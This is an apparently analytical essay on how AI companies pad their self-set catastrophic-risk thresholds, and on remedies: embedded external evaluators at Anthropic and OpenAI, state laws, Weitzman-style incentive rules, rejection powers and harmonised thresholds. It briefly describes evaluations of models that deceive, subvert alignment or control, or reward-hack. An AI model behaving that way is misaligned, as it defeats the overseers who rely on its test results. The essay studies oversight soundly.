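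Gujarat's auditors were already so often dishonest that stricter checks were unlikely to make them less honest. The risk is probably greater at an AI company, because some of its staff joined to prevent a catastrophe. But those employees may see an outside reviewer as an ally rather than a sign of distrust. An employee who thinks the threshold should be 60 is more likely to win the argument if an outsider will also see the evidence, provided the employee can safely talk to the outsider.

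### From veto to employee badge

Anthropic had a general veto over publication of METR's 2026 review of its February risk report, as well as a right to remove sensitive information. Their agreement included these terms because the two organisations were still trying out the process. METR received unpublished material on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and finished on April 27.

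Anthropic did not use its power to redact or veto METR's review. METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared. But even an unused veto can influence a review, since a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften the draft. METR's criticism of the staff survey was severe enough to suggest that it hadn't softened much. METR said it wanted later agreements to let Anthropic redact reviews but not veto them.

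Under Anthropic's policy, formal reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That wording would not rule out a firm that earned most of its income from AI developers.

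Anthropic chooses the reviewers for these formal reviews after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers get the risk report within a week of the board and the trust, redacted only where the law requires it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy doesn't require it to wait for those comments before releasing a model.

GovAI criticised version 3.0 of the policy because it made outside reviews compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to order a review of all or part of a risk report whenever it wants. This is an improvement because the trust doesn't have to wait for executives to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. But the trust may order a private review, from which the public would learn nothing, and it still can't reject a threshold based on what a reviewer finds.

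In October 2026 Anthropic went well beyond what its written rules require. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, space in the office and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can redact narrow categories of information agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

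This arrangement could let an outsider find slack in a trigger. A METR employee who reads internal discussions might learn that the scientists were working with a figure of 60 while the policy set the trigger at 75. Under the earlier pilot, METR could ask for such a figure but had to rely on Anthropic to supply it. Even with the new access, METR might miss something that nobody wrote down or that someone chose not to mention in front of its employee.

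Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is more accurate about access than about power, because a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only tell people what it found. Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, and its published policy doesn't require it.

Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they become closely involved in a client's interests, which is a risk for auditors who work inside a company. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited a plant for about a day at a time, whereas METR's staff will share an office with the people they are assessing.

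Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR does, so METR's terms aren't typical of Anthropic's outside reviews.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone else sees it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so final tests couldn't have caught it.

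After Anthropic pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on September 12, 2026. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI models behave), and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

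Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. The team will ask whether training encourages this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it can be detected through tests or in the models' reasoning. Apollo insisted on the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers who don't know what the team was unable to see may take its silence for approval.

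Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but says the programme doesn't deliver employee-level access. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead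 to the stronger version.

These projects could help with slack in OpenAI's tests. Transluce, for example, could find that a test makes models look more honest than they are. But neither its project nor Apollo's examines whether the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are set at the right level. Both projects will also end within months, and OpenAI could then change its tests again.

The table compares the terms with those of the reformed audits in Gujarat.

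| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer can see | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Researchers, at random | The plant's pollution | Nothing |
| METR's pilot review of Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Risk report, unpublished supplement, answers to questions | Everything, through a veto it didn't use |
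| Formal reviews under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Risk report with few or no redactions | Confidential information |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Narrow categories agreed in advance |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays |

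AI companies have quickly improved reviewers' access and publication rights, but they still choose the reviewers. A developer that dislikes a critical review can let the agreement lapse and invite someone else. No independent fund pays the reviewers either. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

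### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer inside a company still depends on what employees are willing to say. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

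OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

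Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company's rules forbid. Outsiders can't judge whether the investigation was fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

Whoever is right, other employees may become more careful about what they tell reviewers. In the example of the padded trigger, an auditor finds the 15 points only if someone shows her the scientists' evidence. An employee who thinks a badly worded message could get them fired may not mention that evidence unless she asks about it directly. OpenAI's protocol for its new assessors has a section on discussions with employees, so the company evidently recognises that these conversations need rules. Clear rules could protect staff by telling them what they may say, or restrict them if the rules permit little.

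### A proposal for real audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more demanding system. Independent experts would use private information to verify companies' safety claims. They would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, including its internal use of models, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best that existed when they wrote, and recommend it for advanced AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on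 the company's word. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

Several of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations resemble the Gujarat reforms. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards would check the auditors, much as the back-checks exposed inaccurate readings, and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment, calling for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

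Another proposal is that an audit's conclusions should expire when its assumptions stop being true. If a company passed an audit and a week later raised its trigger from 60 to 75, the audit certificate would no longer count. This would be useful for thresholds that companies rewrite several times a year.

The most important recommendation for slack in the trigger is that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. An auditor could then say that a threshold of 75 is too high. Under the proposal, auditors would also judge each company against regulations, industry best practices and its own policies. Best practice is a weak standard if every company has padded its thresholds, though, because a lenient threshold would then look normal.

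Some of the proposal's more than 40 contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that could gain work from it. These organisations have an interest in how many audits there are, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and they recommend public assessments of how good the auditors are.

### What the laws require

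GovAI notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws therefore start from developers writing their own thresholds, which makes padding possible.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors. They must follow the framework, explain significant changes to it, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't require an audit, and no official has to approve the thresholds.

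A law of this kind could even encourage padding. A developer that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a new reason to write one that it can't easily break, which puts it closer to the plant manager's position. According to GovAI, Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks, which is a sensible reason. But separate documents could also let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the one that regulators enforce.

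SB 53 has one rule that could apply to deliberate slack, a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might have a case if a company told the public that its evidence supported a danger level of 75 when its scientists believed the level was 60, but someone would have to find company files showing this. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect honest errors and many optimistic readings of the evidence.

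New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Here too, developers can meet the publication requirement without getting anyone's permission for the framework.

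Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and their effect on padding will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors could certify a padded threshold every year if they only compare a developer with its own framework, but they could at least make the padding public if they can also question the reasons for the threshold.

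Any law that makes audits compulsory risks repeating what happened in Gujarat, where plants had a legal duty to hire an auditor and a market developed to sell them false reports. A developer that voluntarily invites METR in does so mainly to convince the public, so it gains little from a reviewer nobody believes. Once the law demands a yearly audit, some developers may just want the cheapest one that lets them pass.

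The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most requirements for the thresholds themselves. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk, justify where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and include a safety margin. They give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and model reports. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

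A developer that publishes a trigger of 75 under the code should therefore have to explain to a public authority why it didn't choose 60. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Of these four sets of rules, this one comes closest to letting an outsider reject a threshold. But the Commission would still have to recognise that the threshold was too lenient, using evidence written mostly by the developer.

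## Other ways to get accurate thresholds

Even a good auditor usually starts work after the developer has chosen its threshold. Budgeting researchers have also tested ways to get a more accurate figure at the start, by changing how people are paid or by letting someone reject the budget. A more drastic option is to have someone other than the developer set the threshold.

### A bonus for honest targets

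Soviet planners faced the division head's problem across a whole economy. Factory managers understated what they could produce, got low targets, and collected bonuses for meeting them. Starting in 1971, the government introduced a bonus rule meant to end this, and Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) explains why it should work.

Planners begin by suggesting a target and a bonus, but the factory then chooses its own target. Its bonus rises by b for every unit it adds to the target and by a for every unit it produces above the target, and falls by c for every unit of shortfall. Leaving out a fixed starting amount:

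pay = b × target + a × (output − target), if output is at least as high as the target

pay = b × target − c × (target − output), if output is lower

The rule works only if a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c. Suppose they are $1, $2 and $3, and the plant manager knows she will make 100 units. An honest target of 100 earns her $200. A target of 85 earns $170 plus $15 for the surplus, or $185, and a target of 110 earns $220 minus $30 for the shortfall, or $190.

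If she is unsure of her output, she can ask whether it pays to add one more unit to the target. If she meets the higher target, she gains b for promising the unit but loses the a she would have earned for making it as a surplus, so she is better off by b − a. If she misses, she gains b and pays c, so she is worse off by c − b. Call the chance of missing p. A manager who cares only about her average pay keeps raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

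(1 − p) × (b − a) = p × (c − b)

p = (b − a) ÷ (c − a)

With values of 1, 2 and 3, p is 1/2, so she chooses her median estimate, a target she is as likely to miss as to meet. If c were 11 instead of 3, p would be 1/10, and she would choose a target she expected to meet nine times out of ten. Whoever sets the three numbers can therefore decide how cautious a target to ask for.

The rule also works for the manager whose output falls from 100 units to 85 when a machine breaks down. If that happened in two months out of ten, an all-or-nothing bonus would lead her to propose a target of 85. Under the Soviet rule, with values of 1, 2 and 3, she would earn an average of $191 a month by proposing 100 and $182 by proposing 85.

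Weitzman's result assumes that the manager doesn't expect this year's output to count against her next year. The Soviet government meant to fix the numbers for five years at a time, which Weitzman thought would weaken the ratchet effect but not remove it. Grigoriadis says in university lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because planners responded to higher output with higher targets. A government would find it even harder to promise an AI developer five years of fixed goals, since the technology changes so quickly.

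### What the rule did in experiments

The laboratory evidence is more encouraging. Chow, Cooper and Waller found that a truth-inducing scheme reduced slack only when subordinates had private information. AI developers usually have such information, so they more closely resemble the subordinates for whom the scheme worked.

Attitudes to risk also mattered. Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, moved participants from a scheme that rewarded slack to a truth-inducing one. According to Stevens, this significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants. Weitzman's mathematics may explain why, since it shows that a risk-averse manager chooses a lower target than the formula gives. A company that fears a public failure might likewise promise little even if the rule rewarded it for promising more, and outsiders couldn't easily tell its caution from padding.

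A lower limit based on past performance is simpler than a truth-inducing scheme and may work as well. Stevens describes a 1991 experiment by Chow and colleagues in which such a limit on budgets reduced slack just as effectively. Anthropic has similarly promised to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. Such a limit prevents backsliding, but it can discourage a developer from building a safeguard that it would then have to maintain forever.

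Hobson, Mellon and Stevens suggest in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* that paying for honesty may also make padding seem less of a moral question. Staff who came to see thresholds as financial bets might feel freer to pad any the scheme didn't cover.

### What a developer could forecast

Weitzman suggested using his rule for government contracts, such as one to build a pilot nuclear reactor. The builder knows the likely cost much better than the government does, and everyone eventually learns the true figure. The rule requires a number that somebody will later observe.

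A truth-inducing scheme could work for some safeguard goals. For example, a developer could promise that by a certain date, skilled testers would need at least 40 hours to get past its filters. The scheme would reward the developer more for promising 60 hours than 40, but penalize it for any shortfall. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has dates, but many of its goals have no quantity to measure. After launching its moonshot security projects, Anthropic replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which are easier to quantify.

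A developer could also forecast how well its next model will do on a test of dangerous abilities. The original rule would be a bad fit here, because it pays more for higher output, and nobody should pay a company for making its model more dangerous. But the rule can be rearranged into a payment for output minus a penalty for a wrong forecast:

pay = b × output − (b − a) × (output − target), if output is at least as high as the target

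pay = b × output − (c − b) × (target − output), if output is lower

Removing the first term, b × output, leaves only the penalties. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer pays $9 million for every point by which the model's score exceeds the forecast and $1 million for every point by which it falls below. The developer then expects to pay the least if it picks a forecast that it thinks the score has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. This makes a low forecast expensive, which is what outsiders want if they are worried about surprises.

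Someone other than the developer would have to run the test. Weitzman points out that once a factory has chosen a target, it has a reason to work harder to reach it, which helps planners because they can rely on the figure. A developer that ran its own test could also influence the result, making a low forecast come true by testing half-heartedly. The penalties would also have to be large enough to matter compared with the value of a release.

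None of this works for the danger level itself, because nobody will ever observe it. The company whose scientists put the level at 60 but whose published trigger is 75 might release a model at 70 and see nothing terrible happen. The level may still have been 60, because perhaps nobody with bad intentions tried to use the model. A disaster would show that the safeguards were too weak at 70, but not where they began to fail. The company could therefore keep reporting 75 without ever losing money. Truth-inducing schemes might improve a developer's tests and its promises about safeguards, but they can't reduce slack in the trigger.

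### The power to refuse a budget

In Stevens's experiment, the manager had to accept any budget a student proposed. *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (Schatzberg and Stevens, 2008) tested what happens when the manager can reject it.

The experiment paired 96 MBA students as producers and managers. In each round, the producer proposed a budget and secretly chose high or low effort. Output was either 4 or 10 units, and high effort raised the chance of making 10 from one in three to two in three. High effort cost the producer 20 cents, and low effort cost 5 cents. The producer earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for every unit above the budget, so a budget of zero paid best. The manager received 20 cents for every unit produced, minus the producer's pay.

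Some managers had to accept every budget, while others could reject one, in which case the manager and the producer each received only 50 cents for that round. Everyone played each role in two series of at least ten rounds, so the managers knew very well what a producer could make.

| | Manager must accept | Manager can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Average slack, first series as producer | 82% | 38% |
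| Average slack, second series | 91% | 40% |
| Share of rounds with low effort, first series | 68% | 69% |
| Share of rounds with low effort, second series | 67% | 59% |

Giving managers the power to reject budgets cut slack by about half. Without that power, producers padded their budgets more as they gained experience, perhaps partly because they had seen other people's padding while playing the manager and had come to see it as normal.

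Managers who had the power to reject budgets rejected about a third of those they saw. Each rejection left the pair with $1.00 between them, when they could have expected at least $1.15 from going ahead.

Managers also used this power to bargain for effort. If both people had been purely selfish, the producer would have chosen low effort and a budget with 33 percent slack, the most that a manager expecting low effort would accept. On average, managers accepted somewhat more. Those who allowed more slack expected more effort in return and tended to get it. The bargain was stronger when the same two people stayed together. Slack then averaged 43 percent, compared with 35 percent when partners changed every round, but producers chose low effort in 58 percent of rounds instead of 70 percent.

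A regulator that worked with the same developer for years might make a similar bargain, accepting a looser safety threshold in return for cooperation on other matters. In the experiment, the manager who gave up the money also benefited from the extra effort. But when a regulator accepts a looser threshold, the public bears the risk, though it may also benefit if the developer cooperates on something more important.

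Schatzberg and Stevens also discuss a 2006 experiment by Rankin and colleagues, who found that people's preference for honesty had less effect on slack when the superior had the final say. In that case, subordinates thought more about what the superior would accept. A regulator's veto might have the same effect on a developer's staff.

### Who could refuse a developer's threshold

The managers in the experiment could recognise a padded budget because they had done the producer's job. Someone who didn't know the scientists' figure of 60 might readily approve a trigger of 75. Anyone given the power to refuse a trigger would therefore need the kind of access that METR now has at Anthropic, or staff who had worked on similar tests.

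The rules would also have to specify what happens after a refusal. If a developer is refused permission to loosen an existing threshold, the old one can stay in force, and the developer loses only the change it wanted. If a developer proposes a threshold for a new danger, no earlier threshold exists, so a refusal would leave it with none for that danger unless it also had to hold back the model.

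Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take on this role fairly easily. The company regularly briefs the trust on its models' training and test results, and a small change of wording would require the company to get the trust's consent to policy changes instead of just consulting it. But the trust has no say over other developers, and its members might hesitate to impose a burden on Anthropic that rivals didn't share.

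A public authority could reject any developer's thresholds, so being strict with one developer would not send business to its competitors. Anthropic supports a similar arrangement in its policy. It says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. One argument could cover many similar models, and smaller developers would face fewer demands. Anthropic also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

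Until then, Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could judge developers' arguments under voluntary arrangements. Developers could leave such an arrangement whenever they liked, whereas the producers in the experiment had no other manager to go to. Leaving publicly would still be embarrassing, and more so if every major competitor had stayed.

### Putting thresholds on one scale

Comparing people with their peers can also reduce slack. In an experiment reported in *Using budgets for performance evaluation* (2002), participants padded their budgets less when an internal reporting system showed them one another's budgets and performance. This happened when superiors did not use budgets to allocate resources. When superiors used budgets both to allocate resources and to judge performance, the slack disappeared and participants worked harder.

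AI developers already publish their thresholds, but in words that are hard to compare. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed translating these thresholds into shared quantities, then setting a common minimum and a standard way to measure it. Any company could still choose a stricter threshold.

Their simplest comparison concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, which they took to mean over a year. OpenAI's was progress at five times the 2024 rate, kept up for "several months", which they took to mean three. Google DeepMind's was progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. To compare the first two, they calculated how much progress each would require beyond the normal trend:

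Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

The totals are equal, but OpenAI's threshold requires a faster pace, and so presumably more capable AI, which is why Anterola and colleagues chose it as the floor. A company that has promised to act when progress doubles should readily accept a rule that applies only when progress is five times faster. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either threshold.

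The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on the company's version of the index in April 2026, 16 points more than a model it had released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year between two of its models from 2024 and early 2025. Progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

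The choice of floor matters a great deal. A rate of 2.7 is above Anthropic's own figure of two, although it was measured over only four months and AI may not have caused all of it. Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold, but a developer that had promised only to respect the floor could have waited for much faster progress. The floor also reflects past progress, because a model's score depends on work done before that model could help with research.

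Anthropic had reworded its threshold 12 days before the paper's date, so the comparison was already slightly out of date. Anyone who maintains a common scale will have to keep up with such changes.

Comparing developers' thresholds can also reveal that one is missing. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its High threshold for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy called for no response because it had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the July version still had none. Anthropic could take precautions anyway, but its thresholds didn't require it to, just as if it had set a cyberattack threshold impossibly high.

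Anterola and colleagues propose a floor that both models would have crossed. A model crosses it once its success rate on the full attack is distinguishable from zero, and one success is enough under the statistical test they chose. Testers would have to set the number of attempts and the amount of computing in advance, because models succeed more often when they can work for longer.

### Promises that depend on competitors

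Anthropic has made some of its commitments conditional on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
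| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises address a weakness of self-set thresholds. A company may be willing to accept the burden of strong safeguards if its rivals do too, and announcing this in advance gives the rivals a reason to go first. The promises also compare Anthropic with its competitors, whose safeguards it can't change the way it can reword its own threshold.

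The least reassuring case falls between the first two rows. Suppose two competitors have models as capable as Anthropic's, one with safeguards of strength 80 on an invented scale and the other with 40. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. A single equally capable competitor with weak safeguards is enough to rule out both promises, and it could also give OpenAI grounds to lower its requirements under its own clause about rivals.

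The conditions also leave Anthropic much to decide. It says it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. A company that wants to avoid a delay could doubt its lead or find fault with a rival's safeguards. Such doubts would be harder to justify if companies published results on a shared scale, which may be one of the better arguments for harmonising thresholds even if nobody enforces them.

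### If outsiders wrote the thresholds

A regulator or standards body could set the floor itself instead of deriving it from companies' policies. This would avoid the main weakness of comparing policies, which can show that one company is more lenient than its peers but not that they all share the same slack.

Any floor based on companies' own thresholds also affects the thresholds they set. If a regulator always adopts the loosest threshold in the industry, one lenient company can set the rule for everyone, and stricter companies may loosen theirs to match. If the regulator adopts the strictest, a company's ambitious promise may become law, so the ratchet effect again gives it a reason to promise less. A few developers that watch one another closely could also settle on lenient thresholds without discussing them.

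Anterola and colleagues would answer that a floor at least covers companies with no threshold, and that somebody can raise it later. The cyberattack case supports this. But their floor for automated research shows the drawback of seeking a figure that every company has already accepted, because the easiest figure to agree on is also the least demanding.

An outside author would need another starting point, and the most obvious one is harm. California and New York define catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues connect harm to a model's abilities with a simple formula:

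expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

To use invented numbers, suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year, each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, and each success does $500 million in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, and a model that doubled the chance of success would add another $500 million. If a legislature tolerated no more than $100 million a year in extra harm, the threshold would have to be low enough to cover that model.

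The objection is that outsiders don't know what values to put into the formula. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of their other inputs are their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they could not produce a floor. No existing test covers the whole process of making and using such a weapon while also being hard enough for current models and validated by several organisations. There have also been too few real attacks to show how often one would succeed.

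Developers lack most of this evidence too. Anthropic knows more than a regulator about how its models perform, but it has no private data on how often bioterrorists succeed. The objection that regulators know too little is therefore strongest for test results and safeguards, where access would help, and weakest for potential harm, which everyone has to guess at. A regulator would still be slower to correct a bad guess, since few public bodies could reword a threshold as often as Anthropic has.

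This suggests that a legislature or regulator should set the limit on tolerable harm, and each developer should propose a trigger along with the calculation that connects it to that limit. How much harm to tolerate is a question about values, on which developers have no special expertise and the public has a better claim to decide. A company that wanted a trigger of 75 would have to show why the expected harm at 75 stayed within the limit. It could still choose optimistic inputs, but other people could dispute each one separately, and the company could be made to forecast a few of them, such as the model's next test score, at its own expense.
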